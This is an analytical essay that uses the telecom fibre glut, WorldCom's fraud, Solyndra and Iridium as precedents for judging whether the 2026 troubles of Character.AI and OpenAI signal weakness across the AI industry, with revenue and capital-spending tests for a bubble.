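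In April 1998, an American government report repeated an estimate by UUNET that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by about 12.5 in a year. UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet *backbones*, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, traces the estimate to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist.

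Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, had worked out with his colleague Kerry Coffman that traffic was only about doubling each year. In *Internet growth*, he explains why the higher rate was impossible. The National Science Foundation, an American government agency, paid for the backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well, at about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown almost 17 million times. Even with 500 million users, each would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most people had modems that could receive only 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

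Odlyzko tested whether full links had slowed traffic growth, using figures from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, whose link to the United States was badly congested at the end of 1998. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate, a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. One academic network is weak evidence about the whole internet, but Odlyzko and Coffman found similar growth at many other institutions.

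In a 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko estimated traffic on American backbones. The right-hand column below shows how much traffic there would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from 3,000 terabytes a month in December 1997.

| December | Odlyzko's estimate (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
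| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 38,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 470,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 5.9 million |
| 2001 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 74 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about ninetyfold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, but by 1997 it was only about doubling each year. UUNET's later statements also confused traffic with capacity. In May 2000, O'Dell said that the capacity of UUNET's network doubled every four months. He multiplied each link's speed by its length, so a new link from New York to Los Angeles counted for far more than an equally busy one from New York to Philadelphia. In September, however, UUNET's chief operating officer said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase. Late that year, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling annually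 while capacity grew eightfold.

Other companies planned their networks around the claim. James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, which he took as proof that demand for optical fibre would exceed supply for years. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks in the same belief, according to Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Because their plans relied on the same claim, they were not independent evidence that it was true.

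Engineers at the big networks could see that the claim was wrong but mostly kept quiet. Odlyzko asked them why in 2010 and collected their replies in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful when they asked their managers for money. Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that publishing its own slower growth would make people think it was losing customers.

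AT&T's internet business shows how the claim that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year could survive contrary evidence. Its managers repeated the claim to customers while AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, and they concluded that AT&T was losing market share. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded them that total traffic was only doubling each year, which meant AT&T's share was doubling too. To his surprise, many of them seemed disappointed. The story of a shrinking share had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

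### How much fibre was too much

The claim led companies to build far more capacity than was needed. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, they increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States fivefold. New equipment could also send about a hundred times as much data down each fibre by using many colours of light at once. Together, these changes multiplied potential capacity by about 500. Odlyzko estimates that demand only quadrupled.

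Demand grew less than internet traffic did because the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for the end of 1997 imply the following result over four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share at the end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines and similar services | 45% | 40% | 173 |
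| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If the internet had grown by 12.5 times a year, total demand would have increased about 2,500 times by the same calculation, and even 500 times the capacity would have been too little. So a company that believed the claim could build far too much while thinking itself cautious, and good management would not have saved it unless the managers checked the growth figure.

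Deseret News reported in 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 telephone conversations had fallen 85% since 1999, from $12 million to $1.8 million. Carriers said that the glut was temporary and that much of the fibre was not yet connected to any equipment.

Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.5 billion of debt. Gary Winnick had founded it five years earlier to lay cables under the oceans and sell their capacity to telephone companies. Its network connected more than 200 cities in 27 countries, but the company never made a profit. Gerald Faulhaber, a management professor at the Wharton School, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that everyone had overestimated demand because people generally believed the internet was doubling every three months.

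### What WorldCom's fraud had hidden

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, in what was then the largest filing in American history. A few weeks earlier it had announced that its accounts were false, so many people blamed the failure on dishonest executives, and fraud by itself is weak evidence about an industry.

But the fraud had hidden the surplus capacity. WorldCom's biggest expense was carrying calls and data over its own and other companies' lines. WorldCom's *Report of Investigation*, which a committee of new directors wrote after the bankruptcy, explains that the company had signed long leases on network capacity for traffic it expected to gain. The traffic did not come, and the penalties for ending the leases early were severe. Meanwhile, competitors were cutting prices, and WorldCom had to follow.

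These costs rose above half of revenue, but WorldCom kept telling investors that they were about 42%. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, did this partly by recording running costs as equipment purchases, which let the company spread them over many years. In the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom moved $818 million this way and reported a pre-tax profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million. Over three years, it understated the costs by more than $7 billion.

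When the board asked Sullivan to justify the accounting, he wrote that managers had expected demand to keep growing eightfold a year, the rate he said the industry had seen. He was defending himself, so his account deserves some doubt. Still, in emails from July 2000, an accounting manager who was worried about "a lot of extra capacity" suggested treating the cost of that capacity as something other than an expense. His superiors rejected the idea, saying the accounting rules did not support it, but the company did much the same thing the next year.

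Faulhaber said of Global Crossing, whose accounts investigators were also examining, "Accounting that tries to cover up bad business sinks a company."

WorldCom's case complicates the illustration in which a leader's failure through fraud hardly changes the odds, because the company's true accounts were evidence about the industry even though its dishonesty was not. Before the fraud came to light, WorldCom seemed to be coping with conditions that hurt all its competitors, which was evidence that a long-distance network could still make money. Suppose someone had given the revenue claim for such networks a probability of 0.6, and WorldCom's apparent success had raised it to 0.75. Learning that the success was invented should take it back to 0.6. Learning that WorldCom's real costs exceeded half its revenue should then lower it to 0.43, if such costs were perhaps twice as likely when the claim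 was false as when it was true.

Investors seem to have reacted in roughly this way. Akhigbe, Martin and Whyte (2005), in *Contagion Effects of the World's Largest Bankruptcy*, studied the share prices of WorldCom's competitors, lenders and big institutional shareholders. Large and key competitors lost value, so the bad news about the industry outweighed the gain from taking WorldCom's customers. The lenders and institutional investors hardly suffered, which the researchers attribute to diversification.

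Part of the rivals' loss may also have come from WorldCom staying in business. The chairman of the American telecoms regulator said he did not expect any immediate disruption for customers or to the company's internet backbone (CNN/Money, 2002). WorldCom later left bankruptcy free of most of its debts, so it could afford to charge less. OpenAI's competitors could face the same problem if it used bankruptcy to drop its most expensive computing contracts and carried on.

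### What happened to the internet and its investors

Internet traffic kept growing through the bankruptcies, and Odlyzko notes in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising. Mobile telephony was booming, and even Global Crossing was selling more data services. The collapse was among long-distance carriers and their equipment suppliers.

The surplus made long-distance capacity so cheap that Odlyzko said people should think of it as a free resource. This helped new internet businesses but hurt those who had paid for the fibre. A source quoted in Capacity Media's *Global Crossing* said in retrospect that the demand more or less came, but the revenue from it was the problem. Global Crossing was losing up to $400 million a month in late 2001.

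Global Crossing's successors had a better chance of succeeding. Two Asian companies offered $750 million for control of the company when it filed for bankruptcy. Martin McCue, a telecoms consultant, predicted in Knowledge at Wharton that somebody would soon own whole networks "for pennies on the investment dollar" and that the market would then recover.

### Solyndra and solar power

Falling prices for silicon solar panels helped cause Solyndra's failure, but they were good for people who used solar power. The company, based in Fremont, California, made panels from rows of glass tubes with a thin coating of materials other than silicon. These were harder to make than the usual flat silicon panels. Silicon was scarce and expensive in 2008, however, and Solyndra's panels could compete if its price stayed high.

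Solyndra depended heavily on silicon staying expensive. If a conventional panel needs 7 grams of silicon per watt of output, the silicon costs $2.80 a watt at $400 a kilogram, roughly what buyers without long-term contracts paid at the 2008 peak. At $50 a kilogram, around the 2011 level, it costs 35 cents. Makers of conventional panels could then cut their prices by more than $2 a watt without earning less per watt, while Solyndra saved nothing.

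The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan in September 2009 for Solyndra to build a new factory. Silicon prices had already fallen a long way, and Chinese manufacturers were expanding rapidly with help from their government. Two years later, Solyndra announced that it would lay off 1,100 people and file for bankruptcy.

People disagreed about whom to blame. After a four-year investigation, the Department of Energy's inspector general concluded in *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) that Solyndra's officials had given the government inaccurate and misleading information. Power Magazine's *OIG: Solyndra Misled DOE to Get Solar Loan Guarantees* adds that the department had missed chances to catch the errors, possibly because of political pressure. The former chief executive's lawyer denied that anyone had lied and told reporters that subsidised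 Chinese panels had ruined the company, according to KSL's *Solyndra misrepresented facts to get loan guarantee*.

Both explanations could be right. The misleading information helps explain why Solyndra got the loan, and falling prices explain why it could not repay it. Honest figures might have saved the taxpayers' money, but Solyndra's tubes would still not have been cheaper than flat panels.

Politicians treated Solyndra's failure as proof of a much larger mistake. Critics called the loan wasteful government spending, Fox News reported, and the loan probably cost taxpayers more than $500 million. Solyndra was still coming up in Republican debates four years later, Fortune (2015) noted. Cliff Stearns, the congressman who led an investigation of the loan, said in 2011 that the United States could not compete with China in making solar panels.

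Solyndra's failure was weak evidence against government lending to energy companies, because one bankruptcy is weak evidence about a whole portfolio. By 2014, the Department of Energy had earned about $810 million in interest on its energy loans, slightly more than the roughly $780 million it had lost on all its failures, including Solyndra. These figures exclude the government's borrowing costs, so the programme may not have made a real profit, but Solyndra was not typical of its loans.

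Stearns had a stronger argument, though it concerned American factories. Chinese panels made it hard to manufacture panels in California, but they also made solar power cheaper for everyone who bought them, including Americans.

The failure should have made people more confident in solar power itself. Suppose someone gave the usefulness claim a probability of 0.6 in 2011. A leading start-up was more likely to be driven out of business by cheap panels from other companies if solar technology was improving fast than if it was stuck. If the probabilities of such a failure were 0.30 and 0.10, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the claim's probability rises to 0.82. The numbers are illustrative, but the ratio has to be above 1. People who knew only that a solar company had gone bankrupt would have lowered the probability instead.

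The world had about 70 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2011 and more than 1,800 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the price of a panel fell from well over a dollar a watt to around ten cents in most of the world.

The companies that made the panels did badly. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in April 2012. Suntech, a Chinese company that had recently been the largest panel maker, defaulted on its bonds in March 2013. First Solar, an American company that, like Solyndra, uses a thin coating instead of silicon, survived, so Solyndra's general approach could work. An American fund of solar shares launched in April 2008 had lost more than four-fifths of its value by the end of 2024. The world installed more panels that year than ever before, yet four of China's biggest manufacturers (LONGi, Tongwei, JA Solar and Trina) together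 lost more than 20 billion yuan, or around $3 billion.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. In 2011, people installed about 30 gigawatts of solar panels, which would cost $39 billion at $1.30 a watt. In 2024 they installed something like 500 gigawatts, which would cost $50 billion at ten cents a watt. Manufacturers supplied more than sixteen times the capacity for about a quarter more money, before allowing for inflation. Nearly all the gain went to their customers, which fits the findings of Nordhaus's study of innovators' profits.

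A model developer could fail in the same way if competitors sold equally good models for a tenth of the price. That would be an extreme form of the commoditisation that Noah Smith fears.

### Comparing the three failures

The three failures weakened the four claims in different ways. In the table, each claim is about the failed company's own sector, which is American railways, long-distance networks or solar panel manufacturing.

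| | Jay Cooke and Company, 1873 | WorldCom, 2002 | Solyndra, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Investors would not finance a speculative line, and the bank filled the gap with deposits | Too much capacity, built for traffic that did not come, and fraud to hide it | Competitors' panels became much cheaper |
| Did rivals share the cause? | Some did: lines with little traffic that still had to borrow | Most long-distance carriers did | Most makers suffered from falling prices, though few had such high costs |
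| Usefulness claim | Unharmed | Unharmed | Strengthened |
| Revenue claim | Weakened for new lines, and partly because of the crisis itself | Badly damaged for networks built in the boom | Weakened, because customers kept most of the gain |
| Price claim | False for many bonds bought before the crisis | False for most shares bought near the peak | False for most panel makers' shares |
| Company claim | False | False | False |

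In every case the company claim was false and the usefulness claim survived, so neither result would have helped an investor tell the cases apart. The important differences were in the middle rows. A railway investor in late 1873 needed to find companies that already had traffic and did not need to borrow, and could then buy their bonds cheaply from people who were selling everything. That strategy would have been much less useful for long-distance carriers in 2001, because traffic was short across the industry. A solar investor would have done better buying panels than shares in the companies that made them.

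In all three cases, much of the relevant evidence was available before the failure. Investors could have counted the railways that were not paying dividends in 1872. Coffman and Odlyzko published their first estimate of internet growth in 1998, four years before WorldCom's bankruptcy. Solar panel prices were visibly falling well before Solyndra closed. The bankruptcies persuaded many people who had not looked at these figures, but were much less informative for anyone who had.

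Like the search engines, these three cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often an industry remains sound after a leading company fails. Finding that out would require listing the leading companies in many new industries at an early date, including industries that later failed, and following all of them.

In satellite telephones, one company's failure was followed by others. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a network of satellites that could connect a call from anywhere on Earth, and went bankrupt in August 1999, less than a year after starting its service. Ordinary mobile phones had become cheap and covered most of the places where people wanted to make calls. One competitor, ICO, filed for bankruptcy within weeks, and another, Globalstar, followed in 2002. An investor who concluded from Iridium's failure that the whole business was in trouble would have been right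 to sell. The network was still useful to some customers, however. New owners bought the satellites for about $25 million, and ships, soldiers and rescue teams still use the network.

Odlyzko, who has studied Britain's nineteenth-century railway manias and the telecoms boom, doubts that either is a good guide to generative AI. Railway and telecoms companies knew early on that they would profit by taking business from older forms of transport and communication, but they misjudged how large those profits would be. If AI companies are less sure where their profits will come from, the survival of the railways and the internet is less reassuring for their investors than it seems.

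## What the troubles of OpenAI and Character.AI show about AI as a whole

Iridium's bankruptcy was a good reason to sell shares in other satellite telephone companies, but Solyndra's was a poor reason to give up on solar power. Three questions help to tell whether an AI company's failure or setback is more like Iridium's or Solyndra's.

- *The cause test*: do the company's rivals have the problem that got it into trouble?
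- *The customer test*: did its customers stop paying for AI, or did they move to another supplier?
- *The capacity test*: did the price and use of computing capacity fall?

The cause test requires the rivals' accounts as well as the failing company's own explanation, because the company's managers would rather blame a lawsuit than themselves and may know little about their competitors' costs.

The customer test requires sales figures for the whole industry. Suppose OpenAI's sales fall by $5 billion a quarter. If its rivals' sales rise by about $5 billion more than people expected, the customers have moved to those rivals. If they don't, the customers have probably stopped buying AI. A price war makes this harder to judge. If all of those customers move to a rival that charges half as much, the industry loses $2.5 billion of quarterly revenue even though nobody has given up on AI.

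The capacity test is useful because every developer has to run its models on somebody's chips. But price alone can be misleading. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and often less than $3 two years later, yet Nvidia's sales of AI chips multiplied over the same period. If the price falls by 40% while use doubles, the providers' revenue rises by 20%. If both fall, customers want less computing even at a lower price, which would be strong evidence against the revenue claim. "Use" has to mean chips that are running, because leased capacity can sit idle, as WorldCom's did when the traffic it expected never came.

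### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users chat with AI versions of their favourite characters and is popular with children and teenagers. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it raised $150 million. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

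Character.AI said that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its inability to generate enough cash, according to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. American states and foreign regulators were also investigating it.

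An optimist would stress the lawsuits, which are largely Character.AI's own problem, while a pessimist would stress the costs, which other companies may share. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court figures that help to decide between these views. Bot Mutiny reports the figures, citing the news site 404 Media.

| Character.AI | Average or best month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8m |
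| Computing, 2025 | $10.0m |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0m |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5m |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3m |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8m |

The company had halved its computing bill in two years, but its best month's revenue still would not have covered computing costs. It would have been losing money even without the lawsuits, though they may have hastened the end by scaring off investors who would otherwise have covered its losses for longer.

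Character.AI had tried the obvious ways to reduce its losses. It moved to cheaper chips, cut staff and stopped developing its own models, instead adapting *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and many employees had left because they doubted it would survive.

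In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) generalizes from the company to the sector, calling the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in the AI bubble. He argues that many AI companies have the same costs. He says OpenAI and Anthropic have survived because investors keep giving them money, and Google and Meta because advertising can pay for their AI.

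Koebler is right about companies like Character.AI. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) says that computing costs, which rise with every conversation, put pressure on companion apps in general. An app with millions of non-paying users can lose more money as it becomes more popular.

But he is wrong about Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers therefore covered about 97% of its costs. Character.AI's customers would have covered at most 40% of its costs in August, even if its revenue had been as high as in its best month.

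The difference probably has a lot to do with who the customers are. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which pay for software that writes code and does other work. In early 2026, Evans thought Anthropic had no consumer strategy and that almost none of the public had heard of it. Character.AI's failure is therefore evidence about selling conversation to the public, much as Excite's was evidence about portals. It bears on the half of OpenAI's business that depends on ChatGPT's users, most of whom don't pay, but hardly at all on selling AI to programmers.

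On the customer test, many of Character.AI's users had neither left AI nor moved to a competitor, but they had never paid enough. The company's buyer is taking over 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). This supports the usefulness claim, at least if people use a chatbot because they value it, but counts against the revenue claim for this kind of product.

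The sale gives a rough idea of what the business was worth without its debts. On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to buy the platform for $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). An auction on 1 December raised the price to more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney, which had ordered Character.AI to stop using Disney characters the year before, agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. A judge is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

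The two deals total a little over $52 million, about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The creditors might recover much of their money, but the shareholders can expect little or nothing. The buyer plans to keep the platform running, though without the accounts of users under 18. It therefore thinks the service can make money for an owner who pays $32 million, perhaps with lower costs or fewer legal risks, even if the service was never worth what it cost to build.

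Character.AI was too small to be a useful case for the capacity test. It was spending about $84 million a year on computing, an amount OpenAI's costs reach in about nine hours. No sizable provider would have noticed the difference.

### OpenAI's slowdown and Anthropic's growth

OpenAI's finances are closer to Character.AI's than to Anthropic's. Its adjusted third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, revenue covered only about 43% of its costs.

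| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | At least $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Latest fundraising | $11bn secured by early November, of up to $20bn sought | $81.3bn raised in its share listing |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $30. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while OpenAI might record $70 of revenue. The profit is the same, so this accounting difference cannot explain the gap between their losses.

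A loss is also not the same as cash spent, as 金融界 warns. Paying staff in shares adds to the loss without using cash, and paying in advance for computing uses cash before it adds to the loss. If OpenAI did use cash at the rate of its adjusted loss, the full $20 billion it is trying to raise would extend its existing cash by less than six months. Anthropic's $81.3 billion would cover its operating loss for more than 30 years, though the company clearly plans to expand before then, given how much computing it has promised to buy.

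After Character.AI stopped developing its own models, it presumably spent most of its computing budget on answering users. OpenAI also spends heavily on developing future models. It could cut that spending if it had to, but it would soon fall behind its rivals. The comparison therefore makes OpenAI's position look somewhat worse than it is. OpenAI doesn't publish what it costs to run its models for its existing customers, which is the figure needed for a proper comparison.

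OpenAI's adjusted loss for each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. But revenue grew by $3.3 billion and the loss by $0.8 billion, so costs grew by $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, the margin would keep improving, but OpenAI would still lose more money every quarter. Evans makes a similar point about a diagram from OpenAI's finance chief that showed revenue growing along with computing. If each extra dollar of revenue needs another dollar of equipment, he notes, the business doesn't become more profitable as it grows.

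The customer test can use sales for the first three quarters of 2026, which can be calculated from the growth rates in Dina's article.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7bn | $4.7bn | $10.4bn | 55% |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn | $11.5bn | $18.2bn | 37% |
| Third quarter | $10.0bn | $17.0bn | $27.0bn | 37% |

OpenAI's slow second quarter was clearly the company's own problem. OpenAI added about $1 billion of revenue while Anthropic added nearly $7 billion, so customers were spending far more on AI but choosing the rival. In the third quarter OpenAI kept pace again. Its business sales doubled and came to more than half of its revenue.

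According to Dina, Bloomberg credited OpenAI's recovery to new models, a bigger push into agents and aggressive price cuts. Rivals have to match such cuts or risk losing customers, so a good quarter for OpenAI can also be evidence of the commoditisation that Noah Smith and Gruber feared.

OpenAI's annualised revenue then stalled at about $50 billion at the end of September and, as 每日经济新闻 reports, was hardly different two months later. At that rate, OpenAI would still bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, but it had expected annualised revenue of about $60 billion by then.

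Reports give two reasons for OpenAI's troubles. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 is OpenAI's own problem, but slowing demand could affect other AI companies too. However, Deutscher also cites a source who said that OpenAI "believes broader trend lines remain strong." Consumers and businesses buy different things for different reasons, so a slowdown among both is more worrying than a slowdown among only one of them. It could still be OpenAI's own problem, because the same disappointing model serves both.

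Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will help to show whether OpenAI's problem is its own. If Anthropic's sales grew strongly in October and November, OpenAI's customers probably preferred a competitor, but if its sales stalled, the two companies probably shared the problem. Investors seem to expect strong growth, since Anthropic's shares closed at a record on 4 December. But its growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some slowing was inevitable, because a company can't keep more than doubling its sales every three months.

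OpenAI shares some of its other weaknesses with Anthropic. Evans points out that neither company has an older business to pay for its losses, and that no developer has a *network effect*, which makes a product better for each user as more people use it. Other weaknesses are specific to OpenAI, which Evans describes as having spent a year trying everything at once, including app platforms, a web browser, a social video app and medical research.

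The $20 billion gap between OpenAI's revenue figures in October shows why the cause test matters. Landymore reports that people took it as an admission that AI companies' business models were weaker than their leaders claimed. But much of the gap came from how sales are counted, so it showed very little about what customers were paying OpenAI or anyone else.

Investors financed Anthropic's listing the same autumn they held back from OpenAI. If they had lost faith in AI, they would not have financed Anthropic either. They were more doubtful about OpenAI, or about its price.

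### Why Anthropic's success does not settle the matter

It would be equally wrong to conclude from Anthropic's accounts that the industry will repay its capital. Anthropic still made a loss after counting all its costs, and it is one company. Even if it became very profitable, for the revenue claim to be true somebody would also have to recover the money that OpenAI, Character.AI and others had spent.

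Anthropic's margin also depends on what it pays for computing. If it pays a provider $5 billion a quarter for capacity that the provider can't supply profitably for less than $7 billion, Anthropic's quarterly profit is $2 billion higher than it would be at a sustainable price, and the provider's is $2 billion lower. A developer can thus make money because its suppliers are losing it, as internet companies did when long-distance capacity was almost free. Testing the revenue claim therefore requires adding up profits and losses across the whole supply chain.

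Some of Anthropic's customers may not be able to keep paying either. A start-up that buys Claude with venture capital counts as a paying customer until its investors stop funding it. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its revenue comes from such start-ups.

### The excuse that fits every failure

If Character.AI failed because of problems with companion apps and OpenAI slowed because of GPT-6.2, a critic may ask what could ever count against AI as a whole. By December 2026 an optimist could explain every piece of bad news separately: families had sued Character.AI, OpenAI's customers didn't like its latest model, CoreWeave had borrowed heavily, and Nvidia's managers had broken the company's reporting rules.

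Each explanation is plausible, but it is much less plausible that all four are complete. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being complete, independently of the others. The chance that all four are complete is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance that at least one company's trouble had a cause that others share. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone who offers a fourth excuse should be less confident in the other three.

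Pessimists may be tempted to do the same. Anthropic's growth doesn't fit the view that the economics of AI don't work, but a pessimist can call Anthropic the exception, and do the same with the next profitable developer.

Both sides can avoid this by naming in advance the results that would change their minds. The revenue claim would be much less credible if revenue stayed far below what the industry's capital spending requires, if both the price and the use of computing capacity fell, or if several developers failed for the same reason.

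### Revenue against capital spending

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simple condition for AI equipment to pay for itself:

AI revenue in a year ≥ capital spending / *L* + running costs + *r* × *K*

Here *L* is the number of years the equipment stays useful, *K* is the capital invested and *r* is the yearly return that investors require on that capital. The first term spreads the cost of the equipment over its life. The last term is what investors could have earned elsewhere.

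Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending would be about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. The table shows how much revenue the 2026 spending alone would need in its first full year, before running costs, if investors require a 10% annual return. The last column compares this with the combined third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized to about $108 billion.

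| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue needed in a year | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $332bn | 33% |
| 5 years | $230bn | 47% |
| 8 years | $172bn | 63% |

The real gap could be smaller, because Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI and some of the equipment isn't running yet. It could also be larger, because the table leaves out electricity, staff and everything that companies bought before 2026. Chip makers' sales can't be added to the industry's income to fill the gap, because those sales are what the industry spends. Nvidia sold $75.2 billion of data-centre products in one quarter early in 2026, nearly three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in the third quarter.

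Revenue has been growing fast enough to close such a gap. If the two developers' sales grew by 20% a quarter, much less than the third quarter's 48%, they would reach $230 billion a year in a little over four quarters. At 10% a quarter, they would need about two years. Two flat months at OpenAI prove little, but they are worth watching because the time needed depends so much on the growth rate.

The requirement also grows each year the spending continues. If the industry keeps spending $765 billion a year on equipment that lasts five years, then after five years $765 billion of equipment will wear out every year, and investors will require about $190 billion on top of that. Customers would then have to pay about $950 billion a year plus running costs, roughly nine times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned at their third-quarter annual rate.

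An optimist could therefore commit now to a figure for the industry's annual revenue. If spending continues at the 2026 rate for three years, about $460 billion of equipment will be wearing out each year by the end of 2028. If customers are then paying the industry much less than that, and companies haven't cut their spending, the revenue claim will be seriously in doubt. For OpenAI and Anthropic to reach the figure by themselves, their sales would have to grow by 17% or 18% every quarter, though other companies' AI sales would also count toward it.

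This test isn't perfect. Companies could meet it by cutting spending instead of raising revenue, and they would still have to recover what they had already spent. Equipment that looked like a waste of money in 2028 could also prove worthwhile if a very useful new model came out in 2029, though the chips might be nearly worn out by then.

A more immediate measure is whether companies can pay for the equipment out of the cash their businesses bring in. The negative free cash flow that the European Central Bank found implies that, by late 2026, most of the biggest cloud companies could not, even with cash from businesses unrelated to AI.

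Spending more than one earns is normal early in a building boom, so it isn't evidence that AI revenue will fall short. But it weakens Mallaby's argument that the giants can pay for AI out of older, profitable businesses until that revenue arrives, because they now also depend partly on lenders, who may be less patient. OpenAI's failure might make many lenders reconsider at the same time.

### Computing capacity and further failures

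Less information is public about the price and use of computing capacity. Developers rent much of it under private contracts that last for years, so the hourly prices that providers advertise apply to only part of the market. Shares in compute providers fell sharply on 4 December, and CoreWeave was paying more to borrow, but both reflect investors' fears about future prices. Anthropic's new contracts suggest that at least one large customer expected to need more capacity.

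Contracts for computing are a poor measure of how much a company actually uses. According to Evans, OpenAI reported using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when it claimed to have commitments for 30 gigawatts. If it uses much less than it has promised to pay for, the gap will appear in its reported usage before it appears in its suppliers' accounts. Investors can compare Anthropic's usage with its commitments in the same way.

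Character.AI is one clear example of a well-known AI company whose customers would not pay enough to cover its computing costs. Two or three more such failures would greatly weaken the case for investing in AI. A developer that sold to businesses and failed for this reason would be much stronger evidence than another companion app.

To judge whether an AI developer failed for a reason its rivals share, investors should ask whether its customers paid enough to cover the cost of serving them. Running out of money doesn't count as a shared reason, because every insolvent company has done so. If customers did pay enough, the developer may have failed because it spent too much on its next model or because its lenders panicked. If they didn't, and its prices were in line with its rivals', the rivals probably have the same problem.

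### Tests for a bubble

Economists have also looked for a bubble directly, by comparing prices with what the assets should be worth. This concerns the price claim more than the revenue claim. Wang and Chen, whose paper dates from May 2026, propose to combine five kinds of evidence:

1. How far each company's business really depends on AI, as opposed to its marketing.
2. How far its price exceeds an estimate of its value based on future cash.
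3. Whether its price has been rising in the self-reinforcing way typical of bubbles.
4. Whether news coverage, investor enthusiasm and sales of new shares are growing faster than the business.
5. Whether its capital spending can pay for itself, using the condition above.

They apply the tests to each layer of the industry, since chip makers can be sound while start-ups are overpriced. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They worry most about highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centres. They find the prices of the largest listed suppliers, which had large sales and high margins, better supported.

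The paper is less of a test than this may suggest, because Wang and Chen present no new measurements. They set out a research plan and base their verdict on evidence others had published. They do raise a difficulty with any such test, described by the economist Eugene Fama. If a price looks too high, either investors have made a mistake or the researcher has misjudged what the asset is worth, and the price alone doesn't show which. This is Duhem's problem again, with the researcher's model of the asset's value as the extra assumption.

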